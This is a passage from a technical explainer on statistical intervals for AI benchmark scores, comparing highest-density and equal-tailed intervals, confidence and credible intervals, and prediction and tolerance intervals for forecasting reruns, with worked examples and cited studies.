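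The shortest stretch of draws is an erratic estimate of the HDI, because many stretches have almost the same length. For a score of 80 out of 100, the HDI is barely shorter than the equal-tailed interval, so random gaps between draws can easily determine which stretch is shortest. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 simulated sets of draws for each of several distributions and sample sizes. The shortest stretches tended to be too short, and they held less of the true probability than any other kind of interval tested. Equal-tailed limits were steadier for symmetric distributions, but for lopsided ones the limit in the long tail was also unsteady, because few draws land there.

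Their remedy is to average several draws around each limit, with weights chosen to minimise the error. This made the HDI about as stable as the equal-tailed interval. They suspect that equal-tailed intervals are now preferred largely because they are easier to compute, and note that HDIs were the standard before simulation became common. They also agree with *Bayesian Inference in Statistical Analysis* (Box and Tiao, 1973) that the HDI is generally the better summary. For a benchmark score, taking more draws is usually enough to reduce simulation noise. With 1,000 independent draws, the lower equal-tailed limit for 80 out of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, as large as the gap between the two conventions. With 100,000 draws, it is 0.04 points.

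Bowyer and colleagues used equal-tailed intervals in their main simulations and repeated one set, for the F1 score, with HDIs. For tasks where a model has to find the relevant items in a collection, the F1 score combines the share of its selections that are relevant with the share of relevant items it selects. With equal-tailed intervals, the Bayesian method stayed close to its nominal coverage while the bootstrap fell short. Bowyer and colleagues present the HDI version in an appendix as a check that the choice of interval doesn't drive this result, but give no figures for the difference. The check doesn't cover plain accuracy on short tests with near-perfect scores, where the two conventions differ most.

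Software defaults also differ. The Python library ArviZ used to report a 94% HDI, a level its developers chose as a reminder that any such choice is arbitrary. According to a comment in mmm-framework's *Source code for mmm_framework.utils.arviz_compat*, version 1 switched to an 89% equal-tailed interval. For 80 correct answers out of 100, this change of default would narrow the reported range from about 72–87% to about 73–85%.

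### Posteriors with two peaks

Suppose a company serves one of two models under the same name and doesn't disclose which. Earlier tests with 1,000 questions each put one model's accuracy at about 70% and the other's at about 90%, and the evaluator considers both models equally likely. The prior is an equal mixture of Beta(700, 300) and Beta(900, 100). The evaluator runs the 100-question benchmark, and the model answers 80 questions correctly. The posterior has one peak near 71%, with 84% of the probability around it, and another near 89%, with the remaining 16%.

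The equal-tailed interval runs from about 68% to 90%. The highest density region has two separate pieces, from about 68% to 74% and from about 88% to 90%. The gap between them covers most of the equal-tailed interval but holds less than 3% of the posterior probability. It also contains the observed score of 80%, which is an unlikely accuracy for either model. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the same contrast in general terms, noting that equal-tailed intervals are always in one piece and sometimes span a region of low density.

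Hyndman (1996) argues in *Computing and Graphing Highest Density Regions*, in a passage quoted by the software company SAS (2016), that such regions are often the most appropriate summary of a distribution. His function *hdr_table* lists the limits and peak of each piece of a region. A program that searches for the shortest stretch of draws can't do this, because it always returns a single interval, which in this example would also span the gap. Liu and colleagues warn that with few draws it can be hard to tell whether a posterior has one peak or several, so an evaluator should plot the draws before choosing a summary. With a uniform prior and independent questions, a single benchmark score always gives a posterior with one peak, so a second peak has to come from the prior or from a more complicated model of the data.

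## Why neither interval describes the spread of runs

Equal-tailed intervals, HDIs and confidence intervals all give a range for an accuracy. Somebody who is about to run the benchmark again wants a range for a score, and it is tempting to use the published interval for that. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. Confidence intervals and credible intervals are about a parameter, such as fixed-benchmark accuracy.
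2. More runs locate fixed-benchmark accuracy more precisely, so both kinds of interval for it get narrower. With enough runs, their width approaches zero.
3. More runs don't make the individual scores agree more closely with each other.

The width of either interval doesn't measure the spread of the runs, because testing a model more often narrows the interval without making the model more consistent.

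Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of single-run scores on the same questions, which is 2.2 points for the invented benchmark. The average of $R$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{R}$, or 0.7 points for ten runs and 0.2 points for 100, while $\sigma$ stays at 2.2. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) calls the standard error a measure of *inferential uncertainty* and the standard deviation a measure of *outcome uncertainty*. In its example, a researcher with a large enough sample can know the average height of men very precisely, but individual men's heights still vary as much as before.

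### From ten runs to 1,000

Suppose an evaluator runs the invented benchmark ten times and the scores average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Student's *t* interval multiplies the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% confidence interval for fixed-benchmark accuracy is therefore 80% ± 1.6. The table shows what happens with more runs if the average and standard deviation stay the same.

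| Runs so far | Standard deviation of single runs | 95% interval for fixed-benchmark accuracy | Share of new runs inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 78.4% to 81.6% | 53% |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 79.6% to 80.4% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 79.9% to 80.1% | 5% |

The last column uses the normal distribution, but real scores on 100 questions are whole percentages, which changes the figures slightly. The interval from ten runs contains three possible scores (79%, 80% and 81%), and 50% of runs produce one of them. The interval from 100 runs contains only 80%, which 18% of runs score. If fixed-benchmark accuracy were 80.5%, the interval from 1,000 runs would almost certainly lie between 80% and 81% and contain no possible score. It could still be a good confidence interval, because it is meant to contain the accuracy of 80.5%, not individual scores.

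The table assumes that the average of the earlier runs equals the true accuracy, which it rarely does exactly. To allow for this, compare the next score with that average. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/R}$. The interval extends $m\sigma/\sqrt{R}$ on each side, where $m$ is the multiplier. Measured in standard deviations of the difference, that is

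$$\frac{m\,\sigma/\sqrt{R}}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/R}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{R+1}}.$$

This is 0.68 for ten runs and 0.20 for 100 runs, so the interval again contains about half and about 16% of new runs, respectively. The share falls towards zero as $R$ grows.

Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, found the same pattern in simulated psychology studies. In each of 50,000 trials, they drew an original sample and a replication sample from one normal population and checked whether the original's 95% confidence interval contained the replication's average. With 500 observations in the original and 25 in the replication, it did so in only 32.9% of trials. The ratio is the same for 20 runs followed by one more, where the formula with a multiplier of 1.96 gives 33%. With 25 observations in the original and 500 in the replication, the interval contained the replication's average in 94.6% of trials.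 A very large replication has an average close to the population mean, which the confidence interval is meant to estimate. So a confidence interval for fixed-benchmark accuracy does work as a forecast of the average of a very long series of further runs.

### The same numbers from a credible interval

A Bayesian evaluator with the same ten scores needs priors for their long-run average and their spread. The standard choice is flat over the average and the logarithm of the standard deviation. If the scores are approximately normal, the posterior for fixed-benchmark accuracy is then a *t* distribution centred on 80% and scaled by the standard error. The 95% credible interval is 78.4% to 81.6% after ten runs and 79.6% to 80.4% after 100, the same as the confidence intervals. Because the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, the equal-tailed interval and the HDI are identical.

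With a credible interval, the evaluator can say that the mean score has a 95% probability of lying between the limits from ten runs, but about half of new runs will score outside them. The interval still shrinks as runs accumulate, even with an informed prior. To forecast the score of a new run, a Bayesian has to add run-to-run variation to the posterior uncertainty about the mean, just as a frequentist has to add it to the standard error.

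### When the interval comes from a single run

The developer's 80% ± 7.8 comes from one run and is an interval for population accuracy. Suppose a second team writes 100 fresh questions of the same kind and runs the same model on them. Each team's score has a standard deviation of 4.0 points around population accuracy. The second score can be too high when the first is too low, so the gap between them varies more than either score does. Its variance is $4.0^2 + 4.0^2$, and its standard deviation is $4.0\sqrt{2}$, or 5.7 points. The interval extends $1.96 \times 4.0$ points on each side, which in units of that gap is

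$$\frac{1.96 \times 4.0}{4.0\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.39.$$

A normally distributed quantity is within 1.39 standard deviations of its mean 83.4% of the time, so on average an interval of this kind contains the second team's score in about five cases out of six.

If the second team uses the developer's own 100 questions, each score has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points around fixed-benchmark accuracy, and the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of $2.2\sqrt{2}$, or 3.2 points. The interval extends 2.5 of these larger standard deviations on each side, so it contains about 99% of reruns, and its stated 95% is wrong for both kinds of repetition.

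These percentages are averages over all the scores the developer could have got first. An interval centred on the true accuracy contains about 95% of scores from fresh questions. Any other interval of the same width contains fewer, so the average is below 95%. *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) reports that when the spread is known, the median share is 89.6%, higher than the mean of 83.4%, because a few badly placed intervals pull the mean down. If the developer had happened to score 86%, the interval would run from 79.2% to 92.8% and contain only 56% of scores from fresh questions. A developer with a single score can't tell how far it is from the true accuracy.

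Error bars of one standard error are much less likely to contain the next study's average. Cumming calculates that they do so only about 52% of the time, and that the two studies' bars don't overlap about one time in six. So if two teams tested the same model on separate sets of 100 questions and printed ± 4.0, readers would quite often see two bars that don't overlap.

Pooling the 1,000 answers from ten runs gives a margin of ± 2.5 points. This is too narrow for population accuracy and too wide for fixed-benchmark accuracy, for which the margin should be ± 1.6 points. The pooled interval would contain about 71% of new runs on the same questions.

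### The confidence-level misconception

Cumming uses the term *confidence-level misconception* for the belief that a 95% confidence interval will, on average, contain 95% of future averages. In 2004, he and his colleagues tested for it among researchers who had published in leading psychology, neuroscience and medical journals. An online figure showed one average with its confidence interval, and the researchers clicked to mark where ten replication averages could plausibly fall. From the 263 responses and the researchers' explanations of their approach, Cumming concludes that a majority, probably a large one, held the misconception. Researchers with this misconception expected about 5% of replication averages to fall outside the interval, but the correct figure is 16.6% on average.

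The clicks alone would be weaker evidence, because someone asked where averages could "plausibly" fall might leave out the unlikely ones and place the marks too close together without misunderstanding confidence intervals. The researchers' explanations make this less of a concern. The finding also fits a broader pattern, as Lytsy and colleagues describe a separate study in which authors from psychology, statistics and medicine gave ranges for the p-value of a repeated experiment that were far too narrow.

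The misconception also occurs in work on AI benchmarks. In their simulations, Bowyer and colleagues correctly counted how often intervals contained the true accuracy. Their summary for lay readers, however, introduces confidence intervals by pointing out that language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. It then explains an interval from 0.82 to 0.88 as the range where 95% of scores would fall if someone ran the benchmark many times. The paper's calculations don't depend on this explanation, but it is the one a non-specialist is most likely to read.

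Some evaluators make the reverse substitution. Wang notes that reports sometimes give the standard deviation of repeated runs on the same questions as their only measure of noise. On the invented benchmark, such a report would give 2.2 points, although the standard error for population accuracy is 4.0. Charts of a model's score during training can mislead in the same way. Every test uses the same questions, so the movement in the score between training steps doesn't include question-sampling variation.

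### Experiments with readers

Hofman and colleagues tested how the choice of error bar affects what people expect from a single outcome. Participants imagined competing in a game where the player who slid a boulder further across ice won 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, versus 100 for the standard one. Individual slides of either boulder had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The difference between two slides therefore has a standard deviation of $15.3\sqrt{2}$, or 21.6 metres, so the special boulder, with its average advantage of 4 metres, wins only 57% of the time.

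Everyone saw a chart based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. For some participants the error bars were 95% confidence intervals for the average, about 1 metre each way. For others they showed the range of 95% of individual slides, about 30 metres each way. The researchers had 1,743 participants after removing people who failed an attention check. Where the caption matched the chart, those who saw confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder, and those who saw the wider bars thought 67%. The first group was also willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent it, compared with 50 for the second group. The improvement in the odds was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars. Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the difference between what the two groups would pay but didn't remove it.

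In a second experiment, 1,830 participants placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to end. With the 4-metre advantage, people who had seen confidence intervals placed the balls with an average standard deviation of about 11 metres, compared with about 17.5 metres for those who had seen the range of individual slides. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. Widening the chart's axis to cover the range of individual slides, while keeping the narrow confidence intervals, reduced what people would pay but hardly changed their estimates of the spread.

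Participants only partly confused the confidence interval with the range of slides. If they had read it literally as that range, they would have expected a standard deviation of about half a metre and near-certain victory, but their average answers were much closer to the truth. Even participants who saw the correct range overestimated their chance of winning, so the error bars weren't the only source of optimism. Still, the two groups were randomly assigned and saw charts of the same data, so the difference between their answers comes from the kind of interval.

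These participants were members of the public recruited online. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Experts who saw only the uncertainty about an average could also substantially overestimate treatment effects. Those who were also shown how much individual outcomes varied judged the results more accurately.

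Economists make a similar mistake with regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes on average with another. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, asked 257 academic economists to predict individual outcomes from regression results. Economists who saw the results in the standard journal format thought the outcomes were more predictable than the model justified. Many ignored the error term, which represents how far individual cases differ from the average relationship. Adding graphs to the statistics didn't help, but economists who saw only the graphs did better.

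None of these experiments used benchmark scores. The closest equivalent would be showing readers a developer's average of 100 runs, published as 80% ± 0.4. A reader who made the same mistake as the boulder players would be surprised if a rerun scored 77%, even though about one run in eight on the invented benchmark scores 77% or lower.

### Is a single-run interval a fair rough guide?

How well the developer's ± 7.8 works as a rough guide to reruns on the same questions depends on how the variance splits between questions and runs. Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston (2016), in *On variation and uncertainty*, say that readers of research in general can treat a 95% confidence interval as an 83% prediction interval for the average of a replication, and they count this among its advantages over a p-value. The 83% figure is correct for a benchmark of the same length with fresh questions, but for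 reruns on the same questions the percentage varies with that split.

Write $V_q$ for the question part of the variance and $V_r$ for the run part. The single-run interval extends $1.96\sqrt{(V_q+V_r)/N}$ on each side, and the gap between two runs on the same questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2V_r/N}$. For the interval to contain 95% of reruns, the two square roots have to be equal, which requires

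$$V_q + V_r = 2V_r, \quad\text{or}\quad V_q = V_r.$$

The widths therefore match when differences between questions contribute as much variance as chance in the answers does. Here is how the interval performs for four kinds of benchmark, all with a population accuracy of 80%.

| Questions in the population | Question part | Run part | Reruns inside the single-run interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 83% |
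| 64% always right, 32% half the time, 4% never | 0.08 | 0.08 | 95% |
| 70% always right, 20% half the time, 10% never | 0.11 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 80% always right, 20% never | 0.16 | 0 | 100% |

The objection is partly right. If the answers are independent and the model and its settings stay the same, the average share never falls much below 83%. A reader who only wants a rough idea of how far the next run's score could move can usually use the single-run interval as a generous limit.

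But only the second row gives 95%, and nothing in how the developer computes the interval makes that row more likely. A single score is consistent with all four rows, and changing the temperature can move a model from one row to another. A longer benchmark doesn't reduce the mismatch, because more questions narrow both the interval and the spread of runs, and $N$ cancels when the two are compared.

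Real benchmarks are often further down the table than the matching row. In Zhou and colleagues' pooled figures for 14 models, the run part was at most 0.71 times the question part. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that repeated runs on its 37 reasoning questions had a standard deviation of 0.08 on the benchmark's marking scale, while the limited number of questions contributed a standard error of 0.15. These combine to give 0.17, and a 95% interval based on that figure would contain more than 99% of reruns.

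People also repeat a benchmark to check that nothing has changed, and an interval that is too wide for reruns can hide a real change. Suppose the model in the last row scores 80% one week and 76% the next on the same questions. It answers each question the same way every time, so the lower score proves that something about the model, the software or the marking has changed. An engineer who compared the new score with 80% ± 7.8 would find it well inside the interval and not investigate.

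## Predictive intervals: forecasting the next run

An engineer who reruns a benchmark to check that nothing has changed needs a range for the new score. A *prediction interval* is a range built to contain a future observation, and the Bayesian version is the *posterior predictive interval*. Both allow for the spread of single runs and for the evaluator's uncertainty about the model's true average. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the idea to Laplace, who derived a Bayesian forecast for yes-or-no trials in 1774. Ronald Fisher published the formula for normally distributed measurements in 1935, and the name "prediction interval" dates from 1953.

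### The posterior predictive distribution

Write $\theta$ for everything about the model that affects its scores, such as its fixed-benchmark accuracy and its run-to-run standard deviation. If the earlier scores matter to the next one only through what they reveal about $\theta$, the *posterior predictive distribution* of the next score is

$$p(S_{\text{new}} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(S_{\text{new}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta.$$

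Here $p(S_{\text{new}} \mid \theta)$ is the distribution the next score would have if the evaluator knew $\theta$, and $p(\theta \mid \text{data})$ is the posterior. The integral averages the forecasts from all possible values of $\theta$, giving more weight to the more probable ones. A computer can do the same by simulation:

1. Draw one value of $\theta$ from the posterior.
2. Simulate one run of the benchmark with that $\theta$ and record the score.
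3. Repeat both steps many thousands of times.
4. Sort the simulated scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining range is the 95% posterior predictive interval. The law of total variance splits its spread into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_{\text{new}} \mid \text{data}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_{\text{new}} \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{spread of runs}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{new}} \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{uncertainty about the average}}.$$

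Only the second part shrinks as runs accumulate.

### Several runs on the same questions

Take ten runs of the invented benchmark that average 80% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and treat the scores as approximately normal. With the flat prior used earlier for these scores, the integral has an exact solution, and the 95% interval for the next run is

$$\bar S \pm t\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

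where $\bar S$ is the average of the $n$ scores, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ is the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 represents the spread of a single run and the $1/n$ represents uncertainty about the average. For ten runs, the margin is $2.26 \times 2.2 \times \sqrt{1.1}$, or 5.2 points. The table assumes the same average and standard deviation for other numbers of runs.

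| Runs so far | Multiplier $t$ | Standard error of the average | 95% interval for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 1.6 points | 45.8% to 114.2% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.3 points | 69.1% to 90.9% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.0 points | 73.3% to 86.7% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 points | 74.8% to 85.2% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.2 points | 75.6% to 84.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 0.1 points | 75.7% to 84.3% |

Two scores give almost no information about the standard deviation, so the multiplier is very large and the interval includes impossible scores. After ten runs, further runs hardly narrow the interval, which never gets much narrower than 80% ± 4.3. The true scores on the invented benchmark are whole percentages, with 98.8% of runs scoring from 75% to 85% and 95.9% scoring from 76% to 84%.

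A frequentist can derive the same formula without a prior. The difference between the next score and the average of the earlier ones has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, whatever the model's accuracy. Dividing this difference by $s\sqrt{1+1/n}$ cancels the unknown $\sigma$, so the result always follows the *t* distribution.

The two derivations support different claims. The frequentist claim is that if many evaluators each did ten runs, computed an interval and then did an eleventh run, 95% of the intervals would contain the eleventh score, whatever the true accuracy and spread. The Bayesian claim is that the next score has a 95% probability of lying between 74.8% and 85.2%, given these ten scores and the prior. Tian and colleagues prove that the Bayesian interval with this prior also has exact frequentist coverage for the normal distribution and several related ones. An evaluator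 with ten roughly normal scores can therefore make both claims about the same interval.

Neither claim means that 95% of all later runs will fall inside this particular interval. Francq, Lin and Hoyer (2019), in *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models*, point out that a prediction interval contains its stated share of future data only on average. If the ten scores are unusually close together, the interval will be too narrow, and it will stay too narrow for every later run. With ten normally distributed scores, about a third of intervals contain less than 95% of later runs. Spence and Stanley overlook this when they say that the interval from one original study would capture 95% of 1,000 replications. In their simulations, the intervals captured very close to 95% of replication averages at every combination of sample sizes, but each trial began with a new original study.

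Real scores can vary much more than those of the invented benchmark. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use graded by a language model. The scores averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The formula gives a 95% prediction interval of 58.0% to 80.8%, while the confidence interval for the average is only 67.1% to 71.7%. The lowest score, 57.9%, is just below the prediction interval, but about one score in 23 is expected to fall outside it.

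### One run, then fresh questions

Now suppose the developer has a single score of 80 out of 100, and a second team writes 100 fresh questions of the same kind. With a uniform prior, the posterior for population accuracy is Beta(81, 21). To forecast the second score, the evaluator draws an accuracy from this posterior and then draws a binomial count with that accuracy. The resulting counts follow a *beta-binomial distribution*, which gives the probability of exactly $y$ correct answers as

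$$P(y) = \frac{\dbinom{80+y}{y}\dbinom{120-y}{100-y}}{\dbinom{201}{100}}.$$

Adding up these probabilities gives a 95% interval from 68 to 90 correct answers. The probability of a lower score is 2.5% and of a higher score 1.5%, so the interval contains 96.0% of the probability. Because scores are whole numbers, the probability can't be split more evenly. The Jeffreys prior gives the same limits.

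The forecast has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Uncertainty about population accuracy and the binomial variation of the new score each contribute about half of the variance. An evaluator who assumed that the accuracy was exactly 80% would leave out the first source and predict 72 to 88 correct answers. That range has only an 87% probability of containing the second score under the beta-binomial forecast. Tian and colleagues call this the *plug-in method* and warn that larger samples don't fix it if the second test grows as fast as the first. It works only when the first test is much larger than the second.

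When the first sample is small, uncertainty about the parameter can account for most of the forecast's variance. Hartnack and Roos (2021), in *Teaching*, use data from an experiment that simulated horses' kicks, in which two of 16 kicks with a horn-covered impactor broke a bone. Their 95% credible interval for the probability of a fracture is 2.6% to 34.4%, and they predict between 2 and 36 fractures in the next 100 kicks. The prediction interval is only slightly wider because about 85% of the forecast's variance comes from uncertainty about the probability.

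The beta-binomial forecast assumes that the fresh questions come from the same population and are independent. If teams of question writers differ in how hard they make their questions, scores will vary more between sets than the forecast allows. Toxicologists have a similar problem with untreated control groups, where the share of rats with tumours can vary more between studies than the binomial distribution predicts. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* (Menssen and Rathjens, 2025) proposes two frequentist and two Bayesian intervals for such data. An evaluator would need scores from several earlier question sets to estimate the extra variation.

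### One run, then the same questions again

If the second team reruns the original 100 questions, a single score of 80% is compatible with very different forecasts. A model that always repeats its answers will score exactly 80% again. But if a model has the same chance of success on every question, its score on the old questions is as hard to predict as its score on new ones, and the forecast is again 68% to 90%.

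The marks from one run can't distinguish between these models, because the probability of those marks is

$$\mu^{80}(1-\mu)^{20}$$

for every population with accuracy $\mu$, however widely its success probabilities vary. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two answers to the same question, which equals the question part's share of the total variance. It is 1 for the model that repeats its answers, 0 for the model with equal chances and 0.69 for the invented benchmark. The formula doesn't contain $\rho$, so the data leave the evaluator's beliefs about it unchanged if the prior treats $\rho$ and $\mu$ as independent.

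The forecast depends heavily on this unknown. The run part of the variance is $(1-\rho)\mu(1-\mu)$, and the gap between two runs has twice the variance of one run, so a score of $S$ on $N$ questions gives an approximate forecast of

$$S \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\,S(1-S)(1-\rho)}{N}}.$$

An evaluator with only one run can use a value of $\rho$ from a similar benchmark. Zhou and colleagues estimated $\rho$ for 14 models on their programming problems and got values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. The table gives predictive intervals for a score of 80 out of 100. The first row uses the exact beta-binomial limits, and the other rows use the formula.

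| Assumed $\rho$ | Source of the assumption | 95% forecast for a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal chance on every question | 68% to 90% |
| 0.59 | Lowest value in Zhou and colleagues' data | 72.9% to 87.1% |
| 0.744 | Median in Zhou and colleagues' data | 74.4% to 85.6% |
| 0.95 | Highest value in Zhou and colleagues' data | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 1 | The model always repeats its answers | exactly 80% |

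Borrowing an estimate of run-to-run variation is reasonable only if the settings are similar. Zhou and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.3 and note that a higher temperature could produce much more variation.

A prior that looks neutral can give a worse forecast than any in the table. When a model scores 80% on one run, the separate uniform priors that Hariri and colleagues use for ranking models lower the estimate to 60%. The 95% forecast for the next run is then 51% to 69%, which excludes another score of 80%.

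### What a second run adds

With two runs, the evaluator can count the splits, which are questions the model got right once and wrong once. On the invented benchmark, the model would on average get 75 questions right both times, 15 wrong both times and ten split. A model that always repeats its answers can't produce any splits, and a model with an 80% chance of being right on every question would produce about 32, so ten splits are strong evidence against both explanations.

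The calculation from these counts to a forecast is short:

1. A question with success probability $p_i$ is split with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Half the share of split questions therefore estimates the run part of the variance, which is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{10}{100} = 0.05$.
2. The standard deviation of a single run is $\sqrt{0.05/100}$, or 2.2 points.
3. The forecast also has to allow for uncertainty about the average of the two earlier runs, so its standard deviation is $2.2 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/2}$, or 2.7 points.
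4. If both runs scored 80%, the approximate 95% forecast for the third is 80% ± 5.3.

For $R$ runs, Zhou and colleagues estimate the run part with

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of runs that got question $i$ right. With two runs, this gives the same result as counting splits.

Two scores alone gave an interval from 45.8% to 114.2%. The forecast from the marks on individual questions is far narrower because it uses 100 pairs of answers instead of one pair of scores. The forecast is still an estimate, since the number of split questions varies. On the invented benchmark, that number is between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time, which gives standard deviations from 1.7 to 2.6 points.

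A Bayesian version uses the hierarchical model described earlier, in which each $p_i$ comes from a shared Beta distribution. The Beta distribution that best fits the counts of 75, 10 and 15 has a mean of 0.8 and $\rho = 0.69$. With that distribution, the chance of a correct answer on the third run is 96% for a question the model got right twice, 56% for a split question and 15% for one it got wrong twice. The expected score is

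$$75 \times 0.963 + 10 \times 0.556 + 15 \times 0.148 = 80,$$

so this prior avoids the fall to 60 that came from separate uniform priors.

For the full forecast, the evaluator draws the shared distribution's two parameters from their posterior, then a success probability for each question, then a right or wrong answer to each question. Repeating this many times gives a 95% interval of about 75 to 85. For any one set of success probabilities, the simulated scores follow a *Poisson binomial distribution*, the distribution of the number of successes in yes-or-no trials with unequal probabilities. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* uses the same distribution to describe how many prompts have a success probability above a chosen threshold.

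Both calculations assume that answers within a run are independent, so they leave out faults that affect a whole run. The formula based on $s$ uses the scores themselves, so it includes such faults if they occurred during the earlier runs. An evaluator with ten or more runs should compute the standard deviation both ways. If the scores vary much more than the question-level estimate predicts, something is affecting whole runs, and the evaluator should use the wider interval while looking for the cause.

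### An early use: forecasting an average

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, used prediction intervals to measure how well benchmark scores reproduce. They tested six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two sets of questions about compass directions, such as which way a person watching the sunset is facing. One set had 100 questions and the other had 5,760, and the researchers ran each model up to 30 times. Their interval is

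$$\bar S \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}},$$

where $n'$ is the number of future runs that somebody will average. They set $n'$ equal to $n$, so the interval is a forecast for a second team that repeats the whole experiment with the same number of runs. It shrinks towards zero width as $n$ grows, because the average of many future runs is itself very stable. Setting $n' = 1$ gives the interval for a single run.

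After ten runs of the invented benchmark, the 95% interval is 77.8% to 82.2% for the next ten-run average and 74.8% to 85.2% for the next single score. After 100 runs, the interval for the next 100-run average is 79.4% to 80.6%. After $n$ runs, the interval for the next single score is $\sqrt{(n+1)/2}$ times as wide as the interval for the next $n$-run average, which Blackwell and colleagues use. For 30 runs, it is 3.9 times as wide.

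Blackwell and colleagues recommend adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, perhaps less than one percentage point wide. With default settings, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo reached that width within four runs on the larger benchmark, but two models hadn't reached it after 30 runs on the smaller one. The researchers conclude that more than three runs are rarely necessary with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. But a model that only just reaches a width of one point after 30 runs has an interval for a single run that is almost four points wide, and anyone who plans to rerun the benchmark once needs that wider interval.

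Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow is also risky with very few runs. On the invented benchmark, two runs get the same score about one time in eight. The standard deviation and the width of the interval are then both zero, even though about ten questions would usually be marked differently in the two runs. Requiring a minimum number of runs, or basing the estimate on the individual questions, would prevent this.

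### Does the forecast have to be Bayesian?

For several runs with roughly normal scores, the classical formula is enough, and it gives the same numbers as the Bayesian method without a discussion of priors. The choice is less clear for one run followed by fresh questions. Hartnack and Roos recommend the Bayesian method for yes-or-no data because they know of no simple classical procedure with good statistical properties. Tian and colleagues, however, review several classical methods. One, published by A. R. Thatcher in 1964, treats the correct answers from both tests as if they had been split at random between the two. It excludes a future score if a random split would too rarely give the first test a result as extreme as the one observed. For 80 correct answers out of 100, this gives a forecast of 67 to 90, almost the same as the Bayesian 68 to 90. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage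 but gives slightly wider intervals than necessary, like the Clopper–Pearson method.

The prior matters most when an evaluator has only one run and wants to forecast a rerun on the same questions. A classical interval with at least 95% coverage for every possible $\rho$ must have that coverage when $\rho$ is 0, so it has to be about as wide as the interval for fresh questions. A Bayesian interval can be narrower, but all of the extra precision comes from the prior. If the evaluator has no evidence about $\rho$ from similar benchmarks, a second run is more useful than an argument about priors. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted $\rho$ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

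More complicated models usually require simulation under either approach. A classical evaluator can correct the plug-in forecast with the *calibration bootstrap*, which simulates many data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and checks how often the plug-in forecast would miss a new simulated score. The evaluator then widens the real forecast to compensate. Tian and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, this makes the error in coverage proportional to $1/n^2$ rather than $1/n$. The Bayesian calculation is often easier to extend, because the same draws from the posterior can forecast one run, an average of ten runs or the worst of 20.

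### Intervals for most of the later runs

An alarm for a nightly benchmark needs limits that will work for many runs. A prediction interval from ten runs may be too narrow by chance, and the alarm would then go off too often every week. Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja (2020), in *Reference range*, make the same objection to using prediction intervals as the normal range for laboratory tests, because the interval has a substantial probability of containing less than its stated share of the population.

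A *tolerance interval* deals with this by specifying two percentages. *Coverage Intervals* calls the share of the population that the interval should contain its *content*, and the probability that it does so its *confidence*. For normally distributed scores, Francq and colleagues give the approximation

$$\bar S \pm z\,s\,\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{\alpha,\,n-1}}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% content. The term $\chi^2_{\alpha,\,n-1}$ is a low percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which describes how much a sample's variance can differ from the true one. For 95% confidence it is the 5% point, or 3.33 for ten runs. The fraction therefore replaces the observed standard deviation with a cautious upper estimate.

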